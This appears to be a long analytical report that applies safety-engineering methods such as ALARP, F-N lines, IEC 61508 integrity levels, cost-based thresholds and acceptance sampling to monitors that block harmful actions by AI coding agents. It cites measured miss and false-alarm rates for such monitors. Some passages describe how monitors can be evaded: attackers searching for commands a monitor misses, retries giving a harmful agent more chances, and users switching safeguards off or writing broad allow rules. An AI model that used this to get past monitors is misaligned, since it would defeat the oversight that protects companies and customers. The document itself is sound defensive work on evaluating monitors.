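A software company can borrow this approach but not the numbers. HSE proposes numerical limits for very few kinds of risk, mainly the risk of death. It wrote the document to explain its own decisions, and it asks companies that copy the method to allow for their different context. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often misuses such targets. HSE expects controls to meet the standard of good practice whatever the risk estimates show, which would prevent some of this misuse. For example, a favourable calculation wouldn't excuse a company from keeping backups.

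Even when a risk meets the limit, English law requires employers to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", often shortened to ALARP. Ladkin traces the test to a 1949 case about a coal mine, in which Lord Asquith described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can stop only when that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a company tolerates 2,000 minor harms a year at $100 each, and a better monitor would halve that number, saving $100,000. If the better monitor costs an extra $50,000 a year, the company should buy it, even though the old one meets the limit. If it costs an extra $5 million, the company can reasonably refuse. The law concerns people's health and safety, but the same reasoning applies to lost files.

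### Limits for the invented company

The invented company sets a tolerable frequency for each band and divides it by the number of harmful proposals.

| Severity band | Harmful proposals a year | Tolerable harms a year | Allowed miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 5 |
| Moderate | 500 | 25 | 5% | 20 |
| Major | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Catastrophic | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.02% | 5,000 |

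Monitor Y has these miss rates and catches 80.7% of harmful proposals overall. Monitor X catches 99.9% but exceeds the limits for major and catastrophic harms because it misses every proposal that would cause them.

The allowed miss rate falls a thousandfold from the minor band to the catastrophic one, while the average loss rises ten-million-fold. The allowed rate can fall more slowly than losses rise because the company's agents propose severe harms much less often than minor ones. If they proposed catastrophes as often as minor harms, the allowed miss rate for catastrophes would be one in a billion.

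The last tolerable frequency, a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, is the hardest to justify. It leaves an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If the company accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance instead, its monitor could miss 2% of catastrophic proposals, but the expected loss would be $1 million a year, about twice the total for the other three bands. The stricter figure seems reasonable for a leak of customer records, since customers would also suffer and may have gained little from the agents. For a loss that falls only on the company's owners, it may be too cautious.

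### Do large harms deserve extra weight?

Engineers often limit harms of different sizes with a single line on a chart, called an F-N line. F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) builds a system's curve by adding up, for each N, the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least N people, and plots it on logarithmic scales. The system passes if its curve stays below the limit line. The exceedance frequencies given earlier for monitors X and Y form the same kind of curve, with dollars in place of deaths.

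TU Delft's *Safety Standards* specifies a limit line by the tolerable frequency of accidents with at least one death, a slope and a cut-off. Without the cut-off, the line is

*F* = *C*/*N*ᵅ,

where *C* is the starting frequency and *α* is the slope. With a slope of 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Engineers call this risk-neutral. With a slope of 2, they must be a hundred times rarer. According to *Flood risk evaluation*, the Netherlands uses a slope of 2 for industrial sites, with a starting frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year. An accident that kills 100 or more people may then happen at most once in ten million years. The usual reason for the steeper line is that the public is especially averse to accidents with many deaths.

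The slope matters a lot when losses range from $100 to $1 billion. In the next table, the limit for the minor band stays at 2,000 harms a year, and the other limits are calculated from a line with each slope. The calculation ignores the small contribution that larger harms make to the frequency of smaller ones.

| Severity band | Allowed miss rate, slope 1 | Company's choice | Allowed miss rate, slope 2 |
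|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Moderate | 4% | 5% | 0.04% |
| Major | 2% | 0.5% | 0.0002% |
| Catastrophic | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.00000004% |

The company's limits have an average slope of about 1.2 from the minor band to the catastrophic one, which reflects a mild aversion to large losses. A slope of 2 would allow the monitor to miss only one catastrophic proposal in 2.5 billion. The Dutch rule doesn't produce such extreme numbers in practice because deaths in industrial accidents vary over a much narrower range than the company's losses.

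Evans and Verlander argue that limit lines can give inconsistent judgements about which risks are tolerable. They prefer to minimise the average harm from accidents, with extra weight for large ones if people really do consider them worse. The invented company's limits have the inconsistency they describe. Suppose a third monitor caught every minor, moderate and major harm but let through 0.00002 catastrophes a year, twice the limit. Its expected loss would be $20,000 a year, compared with $510,000 for Monitor Y, yet it would fail the limits while Y met them. That would make sense only if the company considered a catastrophe more than 50 times as bad as its billion-dollar cost.

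Some extra aversion to large losses is reasonable, because a company that can absorb a thousand losses of $1 million over many years may not survive a single loss of $1 billion. But if the billion already includes the cost of bankruptcy, a steeper slope counts that cost twice. It seems better to include everything that makes a disaster worse in its estimated cost, start with a slope of 1, and add aversion only for a reason the company can state. If the losses have an infinite mean, the company can't minimise the average loss, but it can still limit how often losses occur.

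Even regulators hesitate to enforce limits of this kind. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that handle dangerous substances, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction when the concern is purely societal. HSE instead asks companies to make affordable improvements voluntarily.

### The two tables in IEC 61508

The standard has one table for safeguards that act rarely and another for those that act often. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* shows them side by side.

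| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each range excludes its upper limit. Low demand means no more than one demand a year. Rausand adds that demands must come no more than twice as often as proof tests, which are inspections for hidden faults. Anything more frequent is high demand.

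The two columns agree when there is about one demand a year. At that rate, a safeguard that fails on 10% of demands lets through 0.1 accidents a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour, close to the SIL 1 limit in the second column. The columns diverge as demands become more or less frequent, and the invented company's four bands show by how much.

| Severity band | Demand mode | Allowed miss rate | Level by miss rate | Tolerable harms per hour | Level by harms per hour |
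|---|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Minor | high | 20% | none | 2.3 × 10⁻¹ | none |
| Moderate | high | 5% | SIL 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | none |
| Major | high | 0.5% | SIL 2 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Catastrophic | low | 0.02% | SIL 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

With ten major proposals a year, the monitor is in high-demand mode for major harms, so its SIL depends on an hourly rate. The company tolerates 0.05 major harms a year, or about six in a million hours, which is only SIL 1. Applying the low-demand column to the 0.5% allowed miss rate would wrongly give SIL 2. The catastrophic band is the only one in low-demand mode, so its 0.02% allowed miss rate is SIL 3. Using the hourly column by mistake would give SIL 4. Under the standard, the same monitor would therefore need SIL 1 for major harms, SIL 3 for catastrophic ones and no SIL for the rest.

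A safeguard can be important even if it has no SIL. Ladkin reports that the engineer Martyn Thomas objected by asking what happens when a safety function is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours. That requirement can be critical and hard to meet, but it is too lenient for any SIL, so the standard gives no guidance on how to achieve it. The company's limit for moderate harms is also too lenient for any SIL, yet allowing no more than 25 a year would prevent $4.75 million of expected loss.

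### Can a monitor have a failure rate per hour?

The hourly column makes sense for equipment that breaks and stays broken. A valve may stick without anyone noticing until someone tests it or needs it. If it has to close every day, the first demand after it sticks causes an accident, so accidents happen about as often as the valve sticks. A second demand each day would hardly change that rate.

If demands are rare, a test will often find a stuck valve before the valve is needed, so the useful number is the share of time the valve is stuck. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) includes a valve assembly with 2.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. With a yearly test, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so a single assembly would be stuck about 0.9% of the time. This is its probability of failure on demand.

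An action monitor usually fails differently. It can misjudge one command and correctly block the next, with no breakdown in between. The number of harms it lets through is *n* × *m* however often the proposals come, so doubling the proposals doubles the harms.

Converting 0.05 major harms a year to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour is correct, but the hourly rate depends on the company as well as its monitor. At a company with 100 major proposals a year, the same monitor would let through ten times as many harms and fall outside the table. A vendor can't promise an hourly rate without knowing the customer's traffic, but it can promise a miss rate on a specified kind of proposal, so companies should write their requirements as miss rates for each band. The SIL labels add little, and for major harms people could argue about whether a 0.5% miss rate is SIL 1 or SIL 2.

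Outages are an exception, because an offline monitor is like a stuck valve. If actions run unreviewed during an outage, the share of time offline adds to the miss rate. Being offline for 1 hour and 45 minutes a year would use up the whole 0.02% allowance for catastrophic harms. A company can avoid this by making agents wait until the monitor is back.

### Current monitors against the 10% limit

SIL 1 in the low-demand table requires a miss rate below 10%. Claude Code's auto mode meets that limit in some published results and exceeds it in others. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, which is a risk reduction factor of 14. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it missed 11% of the planted commands, a factor of 9. Sampling error alone could explain why the second result is over the limit, since its 95% confidence interval is about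 9% to 13% even if each of the 1,053 testers counts as a separate case. The 17% miss rate on real harmful actions is also over the limit, with a wider interval, and the 81% from the stress test is far over it.

The comparison flatters the monitors in one respect. Ten per cent is the most lenient figure in the table, and the invented company needs something much stricter for its worst harms. If auto mode missed the same share in every band, the company could expect these numbers of harms a year:

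| Severity band | Tolerable | With 7% missed | With 11% missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | 2,000 | 700 | 1,100 |
| Moderate | 25 | 35 | 55 |
| Major | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Catastrophic | 0.00001 | 0.0035 | 0.0055 |

Miss rates of 7% and 11% are both low enough for minor harms and close to the limit for moderate ones. They are 14 and 22 times too high for major harms, and 350 and 550 times too high for catastrophic ones. A monitor that is stricter with harms that look severe would do better, but its miss rate for catastrophic harms would have to be hundreds of times lower to meet the limit. The difference between 7% and 11% determines whether auto mode would pass SIL 1, but it hardly matters to the company.

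### What a SIL requires besides a number

A system needs more than a low failure rate to qualify for a SIL. Rausand divides failures into random ones, such as a part wearing out, and systematic ones, which have a definite cause and go away only when someone changes the design, the procedures or the documentation. Software errors are systematic. IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures mainly by recommending development methods for each SIL, and the calculated failure probability doesn't include them.

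A worked example by the 61508 Association covers a system that reads the pressure in a pipe and closes valves when the pressure is too high. The first estimate of the system's probability of failure on demand is 0.13%. Allowing for duplicate parts that fail together and for tests that miss some faults raises it to 0.34%, still within SIL 2. The valves account for about 80% of the final figure. The computer that decides whether to close them accounts for less than 0.1% of it, because the calculation covers only the computer's hardware. In an action monitor, most errors come from the part that decides, so a calculation of this kind would leave out most of them.

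In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) applies this distinction to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a hardware component fails because they know what it should do and have records of similar parts wearing out. Khlaaf argues that such methods don't suit machine learning, because its failures are systematic and emerge from the whole system. In Khlaaf's view, measuring these failures as if they were random won't reveal the design problems that cause them. Anthropic's review of auto mode's misses supports part of this argument, since most of the misses came from the same mistake about the user's consent.

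A miss rate can still be meaningful when the errors are systematic. Even if a monitor always gives the same answer to the same command, the commands arrive unpredictably, and it will get some share of them wrong. Language models also add some true randomness, which is why Yang and colleagues got different results when they resubmitted the same actions.

A monitor's miss rate holds only for a particular mix of commands. Suppose all the major harms that the company's monitor misses involve one deployment command, which it always allows. Agents propose that command harmfully once in 20 years, so the miss rate is 0.5% and the monitor meets its limit. Then the company adopts a new tool, and harmful uses of the command become 20 times as common. The monitor now misses one major harm a year, although nobody has changed it. It helps to follow Khlaaf's recommendation to define the conditions in which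 an AI system is supposed to work and assess the risk within them. For a monitor, the definition would cover the agents it checks, the systems they can reach and the kinds of request they receive.

#### When the number of proposals changes

The number of major harms that agents propose each year is no more stable, since serious misbehaviour has both risen and fallen from one OpenAI model to the next. If a new agent halved that number from ten to five, the allowed miss rate would double to 1%. If the company then ran four times as many agents, the allowed miss rate would fall to 0.25%. A new agent may also propose harms that are harder to recognise, which would raise the monitor's actual miss rate.

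Other industries have also had trouble estimating this number. Ladkin gives the example of air traffic control, where nobody knows how often aircraft would collide without controllers because controllers have always been there. Companies with coding agents can estimate it more easily because they can record every proposed action, including those the monitor blocks. To find the harmful actions among those that ran, they still have to label a sample. A company should repeat the division whenever it changes agents, gives them access to new systems or runs many more of them.

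A miss rate measured on accidents wouldn't apply to attackers, because they can look for commands that a monitor misses and use them repeatedly. They would also decide how many attempts to make. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards but leaves the security requirements to other standards.

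### What the standards say about AI

IEC and its sister organisation, ISO, addressed AI in safety functions in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that some safety standards forbid AI outright, and it sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
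- Class II covers technology for which those standards aren't enough, but for which engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that close the gap.
- Class III covers technology for which no known methods achieve a sufficient reduction in risk.

One product can contain components of different classes. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while deep learning models are likely to be Class II or III, according to the report. It doesn't classify large language models. Class III currently seems the better fit, since an action monitor has no complete specification of what counts as harmful and its developers can't fully explain its decisions.

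The report also classifies systems by how they use AI. A monitor that blocks actions by itself would be at level A1, where the AI is part of a safety system and can make automatic decisions. At level D, a barrier such as a sandbox keeps the AI from affecting the safety function, so existing standards can apply whatever the class of AI. A coding agent confined by a conventional sandbox might qualify for level D, but a language model that guards the exit from the sandbox wouldn't.

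Two of the report's warnings apply directly to monitors. The first is that training a model on more and more examples can make it overemphasise common cases and "overlook extreme, but critical, conditions", which is how a team could end up with Monitor X. The second is that continually improving a model undermines earlier tests of it. Anthropic has already replaced the model behind auto mode's classifier at least once, and a company that relies on a measured miss rate would need to measure it again after each such change.

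A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part as *Artificial intelligence – Functional safety and AI systems*. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Engineers are meant to use it alongside existing standards. BSI says it also contains specific material on machine learning.

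IEC is also revising IEC 61508. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 (IEC, 2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force. BSI's draft of the new scope includes Class I software, and Class II software if it also meets TS 22440. Its only mention of Class III states that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs it. If large language models are Class III, a vendor could claim a SIL for its servers but not for the monitor's judgements.

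The same draft is mainly about people and the environment, but engineers may also use the standard where a failure could have serious economic consequences, so financial losses alone would not exclude the invented company. The standard doesn't cover a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less than SIL 1, which is the company's position for minor and moderate harms.

#### Using the arithmetic without the certificate

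Carmakers face much the same difficulty with AI that engineers can't fully inspect. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes putting a simpler monitor around the AI to detect failures and switch the vehicle to a safe state. Engineers can verify the monitor's behaviour, so the safety argument rests mainly on the monitor. This could work for a coding agent guarded by fixed rules, but not when the monitor is another language model, because that monitor is as opaque as the agent it guards.

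Carmakers also have their own guidance on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes as extending existing safety standards rather than replacing them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that this guidance assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which nobody has done for cars that drive themselves part of the time. For an action monitor, the equivalent step is dividing a tolerable frequency of harm by the number of harmful proposals. The 2025 paper also finds that its statistical methods work largely regardless of the technology, although machine learning needs extra care because a model may fit its training data too closely and do worse on new data.

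These findings support using the arithmetic even if no monitor can earn a SIL. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes measures for AI agents, such as the rate of unsafe actions, as evidence for a safety analysis, and does not present itself as a safety standard. Ladkin would go further and let developers of any software use whatever methods they like, provided they can show with good evidence that the result is reliable enough. Ladkin also points out that nobody has demonstrated a link between particular development methods and failure rates, so a certificate based on those methods is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears to be.

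This reply is convincing for the invented company's minor and moderate harms. The company has thousands of minor proposals and hundreds of moderate ones a year, so it can check directly whether its monitor misses more than 20% of the minor ones or 5% of the moderate ones. The reply is weaker for catastrophic harms, because the company would see one such proposal in 20 years, far too few to distinguish a miss rate of 0.02% from one of 10%. Evidence about the design would be most valuable for these harms, but the standards are least useful there for a language model.

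## How many false alarms is a caught harm worth?

If a wrong block costs $5, stopping a $100 harm is worth up to 20 false alarms, and stopping a $1 billion leak is worth up to 200 million. The hypothetical company could act on the first figure but not the second, because no monitor can estimate probabilities as small as one in 200 million. Users who face too many blocks also loosen the rules or switch the monitor off.

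### Moving the threshold

Suppose a monitor scores each action for how harmful it looks and blocks everything above a threshold. In practice, some harmless actions score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold eliminates all errors. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better monitor or better information, such as the statements of scope that Yang and colleagues added to users' requests.

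Watcher Live lets customers choose this tradeoff because, according to Apollo Research, a bank's security team wants stronger guarantees than someone building a personal website. Lowering the threshold from its default of 6 increases safety, but also cost and delay. The cheaper Lite version sends fewer actions to the final check and uses a weaker model there. It catches fewer severe actions than the default without reducing false alarms, so it saves money by being a weaker monitor, not by trading missed harms against false alarms differently.

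### The cost of a wrong block

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action costs *pL* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also allows for losses from correct decisions. The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. For example, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats a missed cyberattack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. Elkan points out that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment even when the payment is probably legitimate. Likewise,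 an action monitor should need less evidence to block an action that could do more damage.

The next table applies the rule to the invented company, with *C* at $5. The last column assumes that its agents submit 10 million actions a year to the monitor, including all the harmful ones.

| Severity band | Loss | Block if the chance of harm exceeds | False alarms one catch is worth | Chance of harm in an average action |
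|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | $100 | 4.8% | 20 | 0.1% |
| Moderate | $10,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 | 0.005% |
| Major | $1 million | 0.0005% | 200,000 | 0.0001% |
| Catastrophic | $1 billion | 0.0000005% | 200 million | 0.0000005% |

If an action could cause harms of several sizes, its expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from each. A command with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10,000 harm and a 1 in 100 million chance of a $1 billion leak has an expected loss of $20. The monitor should block the command even though it is almost certainly harmless.

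### Probabilities of a few parts in a billion

The monitor blocks an action when the probability of catastrophe exceeds five in a billion, so it would have to distinguish a probability of four in a billion from one of six in a billion. If it overestimated that probability by ten in a billion on every action, it would add $10 to each expected loss and block every action.

A monitor's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often harm occurs. For example, about 1% of the actions to which it gives a 1% chance of harm should turn out to be harmful. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies for several decision models, the kind that Beno tested as monitors. Across six datasets, the gap ranged from about 2 to 50 percentage points. For one model, Jev, it was 3 points on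 one dataset and 29 on another. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports gaps of 2.6 to 26.6 points when such models choose actions for agents.

The smallest gap that Messoudi and Mansar found for a decision model, 2.4 points, is still about five million times the catastrophic threshold. These gaps are averages over all scores, and the errors may be much smaller for actions that look safe. But to show with 90% confidence that no more than five in a billion allowed actions are harmful, their test would need about 460 million labelled examples, none of them harmful.

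The threshold is less strange than it looks, though, because an average action at this company also has a five in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The monitor therefore only has to decide whether the evidence makes a catastrophe more likely than usual. In general, blocking pays when the evidence is at least *k* times as probable for a harmful action as for a harmless one, where

*k* = (*C* × harmless actions a year)/(*L* × harmful proposals a year).

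The numerator is about $50 million and the denominator is the band's expected yearly loss, so *k* is about 50 for minor harms, 10 for moderate ones, 5 for major ones and 1 for catastrophic ones. A model might be able to make such comparisons, but the answer depends on how often catastrophic proposals arrive, which the company knows least about. If they arrived once in 200 years instead of once in 20, *k* for catastrophic harms would rise from 1 to 10.

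*C* can't really be constant, because a block costs only $5 if the agent can usually get the work done another way, and it can't do that when every action is blocked. If *C* were constant, the same figures would imply that a company without a monitor does better by blocking every action, which would cost about $50 million a year, than by allowing every action, which would cost $66 million.

### Fixing one error rate instead

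In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed instead setting a limit on one error rate and then making the other as low as possible. A monitor does this best by blocking the actions for which the evidence most favours harm over harmlessness. This requires a good ranking and a labelled sample, but not calibrated probabilities. Some classifiers produce poor probabilities but still rank cases well, which is Elkan's reason for setting thresholds by experiment.

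The invented company already has limits on its miss rates, from 20% for minor harms to 0.02% for catastrophic ones. It could look for the settings that meet all four limits with the fewest false alarms. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) uses this approach for patients, limiting the chance that a severe case gets a milder label and then minimising the remaining errors. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for the method, lets users set a limit for each class and the acceptable probability of exceeding it. An action monitor would need a slightly different version, because labelling a catastrophic action "major" does no harm if the monitor blocks actions with either label.

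A threshold that meets a limit on a sample may not meet it afterwards. Messoudi and Mansar limited the share of allowed inputs that were harmful, or, in their document-ranking tests, the share of discarded documents that were relevant. They compared three ways of choosing the threshold:

- Trusting the model's probabilities broke the limit in 42% of the cases they could measure.
- Choosing the most permissive threshold that met the limit on a sample broke it in 52%.
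- Requiring statistical evidence that the threshold would meet the limit broke it in 8%.

In 129 of 282 cases, the third method found no threshold it could certify, which in a monitor would mean blocking everything. The error measure would also need much stricter limits at the invented company, where only about 0.1% of actions are harmful. A monitor that allowed every action there would meet even the strictest limit tested, 5%.

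Setting a limit on the miss rate also ignores the cost of the extra false alarms. Cutting the catastrophic miss rate from 1% to 0.02% would save the company an expected $490,000 a year, enough to pay for 98,000 false alarms, or about 1% of all screened actions. If the stricter limit caused more false alarms than that, it would cost the company more than it saved. The company might still want it, since a leak would also hurt its customers.

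The company could instead set a false-alarm budget, say 40,000 wrong blocks a year, and prevent as much loss as possible within it. The monitor should then block the actions with the highest expected loss, which aren't necessarily the ones most likely to be harmful. This is equivalent to the cost-based rule with *C* set to the value that uses up the budget. Watcher's severity score partly reflects expected loss because it includes harm that an action is likely to lead to. However, Apollo Research tells the model to judge future harm "on the balance of probabilities". An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion leak might therefore get a low score, even though its expected loss is $1 million.

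### Categories that are always blocked

A hard rule in effect sets the threshold to zero for a whole category of actions. For example, Anthropic bans auto mode from sending data outside. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, and organisations can add their own categories. Apollo recommends a similar rule, blocking severity 9 and 10 for every customer.

The advantage of a hard rule is that the monitor only has to recognise the category of action, without estimating how likely harm is. Suppose a ban on outside uploads blocks 2,000 legitimate uploads a year, and having someone do each one by hand costs $50. The ban then costs $100,000 a year, and it pays for itself if it prevents at least 0.2% of the company's expected catastrophic loss.

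Bans on common operations are harder to justify. The product that Beno tested blocks permanent deletion and destructive database statements by default, but asks the user about deploying to production or replacing a file's contents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* which permissions they would never grant an agent. Of the 107 who answered, 61.7% ruled out access to sensitive data and 56.1% ruled out administrator rights, but only 23.4% ruled out deletion. Banning deletion entirely would therefore stop work that most of them would sometimes allow.

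Users may not be the best people to write these rules. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Most participants set most of their rules to "ask", and participants then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. An organisation can avoid this problem by setting rules that block actions instead of asking users to approve them.

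Without a hard rule on authorisation, Codex's reviewer approved 16 medium-risk actions in the test by Yang and colleagues despite rating them poorly authorised. The cost-based rule would usually have blocked them. If a low authorisation rating means even a 1 in 20 chance that the user would object, a possible loss of $100 is enough to justify a block.

### A year of false alarms

Auto mode's two stages show the trade-off in a real product. In Anthropic's launch tests, adding the reasoning stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% and raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. If these rates held at the invented company, and the monitor missed harms of every size equally often, a year would look like this:

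| | Fast stage only | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms | 849,000 | 40,000 |
| Harmful proposals caught | 9,816 | 8,723 |
| False alarms per catch | 86 | 4.6 |
| Cost of false alarms at $5 each | $4.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected loss from misses | $4.4 million | $11.2 million |
| Total | $8.6 million | $11.4 million |

Even with both stages, false alarms outnumber the company's 10,510 harmful proposals by almost four to one. Harmless actions are about 950 times as common as harmful ones, and 0.4% of them set off a false alarm.

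At $5 per false alarm, the fast stage alone is cheaper. The reasoning stage is worth adding only if a false alarm costs more than about $8.50. If we leave out catastrophic harms, that threshold falls to just over $2. The right choice therefore depends mainly on how many catastrophic actions the reasoning stage would release, and we can't estimate that number from 52 real cases of unreported severity. In Anthropic's test of synthetic data theft, which is closer to the catastrophic band, the reasoning stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%. A reasonable compromise would be to let the reasoning stage overrule the fast stage on most actions, but not on those that could expose customer records or destroy backups.

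Screening every action with only the fast stage would probably be worse than the table suggests. An agent doing harmless work would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 screened actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. From then on, the user would have to answer prompts again.

Monitors that check each action against many rules can raise more false alarms than their published rates suggest. In Beno's test, the Jev model was wrong on only 2.5% of the rule checks that should have come back negative, but it checked 23 rules for every action and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. At 10 million actions a year, that would mean about three million interruptions, or about 480,000 with examples added to the rules. Beno warns that rates from this synthetic test don't estimate the burden in ordinary use, but buyers should still ask for false alarms per action rather than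 per rule.

### What users do about friction

People who find approvals tiresome look for ways around them. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users switch to full access, approve commands they don't understand, or write rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost anything. One had permanently approved a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off.

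The habit is at least as common among users of Claude Code. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to permit nearly any command. These users do care about some of what the agent does, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of respondents said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

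Most of this evidence is about prompts, which interrupt a person every time. Blocks that the agent handles itself may be much less annoying. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks, and about 10% of its sessions have since included a block. This account comes from Anthropic, the vendor, which presents a satisfied customer as proof that the monitor works without slowing people down. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of applications built on decision models, finds that the burden of stricter protections may deter developers even when they know about the remaining risks.

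Harmful actions that run while the monitor is off add to its coverage gap. Suppose a company has a monitor that misses 17% of harmful actions and is never switched off, and replaces it with a stricter one that misses 6.6%. The improvement disappears if users switch off the stricter monitor for just over 11% of harmful actions. For catastrophic harms, having the monitor off for 1 in 5,000 actions uses up the company's whole allowance of 0.02%. A strict threshold therefore does little to prevent the worst harms unless the company also controls who can turn the monitor off.

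### Sending the denial back to the agent

A false alarm does much less harm if the agent can recover from it. Claude usually finds another way to continue after a block, so Anthropic describes the consequence of a false alarm as a single retry. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it receives. If every false alarm ended the session, even a rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem for long tasks.

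The $5 assumed here is consistent with the agent recovering from about half of false alarms, if a retry costs 10 cents and interrupting a developer costs $10. If the agent recovered nine times out of ten, the average cost of a false alarm would fall to about $1.10, and the threshold for minor harms would drop from 4.8% to 1.1%. The company could then accept more than four times as many false alarms for each harm it caught.

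OpenAI's recovery rate covers all denials, though, and false alarms may be harder to recover from. A dangerous command often has a safer substitute, but an agent denied a harmless command that was the right one for the task may have to take a roundabout route or leave part of the task undone. The user may not notice this for some time, so a false alarm could set the user back more than a retry would. Retries also give an agent with a harmful plan more chances to get past the monitor, which is one reason to limit the number of denials.

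### Why code reviewers put precision first

OpenAI made the opposite choice for the AI system that reviews its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted a lower catch rate in return for higher precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. They argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, so it ends up protecting nobody. The reviewer should report a possible bug only if

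*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > 0,

where *p* is the probability that the report is correct, *S* is what fixing the bug would save, *V* is the cost of having a person check the report, and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm. This rearranges to *p* > (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). When *V* is zero, it is the same as the cost-based rule for blocking actions.

The formula favours precision in code review because every report takes up a person's time and most bugs do limited damage. Tests or another reviewer can also catch a missed bug before it does any harm. Trębacz and colleagues reverse the priority for the automated checks they use in training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more because no human has to read the false alarms.

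A monitor that returns denials to the agent is closer to the training case, because *V* is nearly zero for most blocks. An irreversible action also leaves no later chance to catch the mistake. The warning about noisy safeguards still applies to minor harms. Most of the company's correct blocks would be of this kind, and each would save only $100. High precision is the wrong target for catastrophic harms. A monitor that stopped every catastrophic proposal and raised 100 false alarms a year would be correct in about one of every 2,000 alarms. Each year, its false alarms would cost $500 and its correct blocks would prevent an expected loss of $50 million.

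## How can acceptance sampling test a monitor band by band?

A company can test its monitor on known harmful actions from one severity band at a time, and accept it for that band only if it misses few enough of them. This is called acceptance sampling, and factories have used it for about a century. If the monitor must block every test case to pass, the invented company needs 14 cases to check its 20% limit on misses for minor harms, 59 for the 5% limit on moderate ones, 598 for the 0.5% limit on major ones, and about 15,000 for the 0.02% limit on catastrophic ones.

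### Testing the inspector

Acceptance sampling began at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Dodge and Romig set out to protect buyers from defective goods at the lowest inspection cost. The US military used the method to test ammunition in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them all untested could have been disastrous in battle (NIST, *What is Acceptance Sampling?*).

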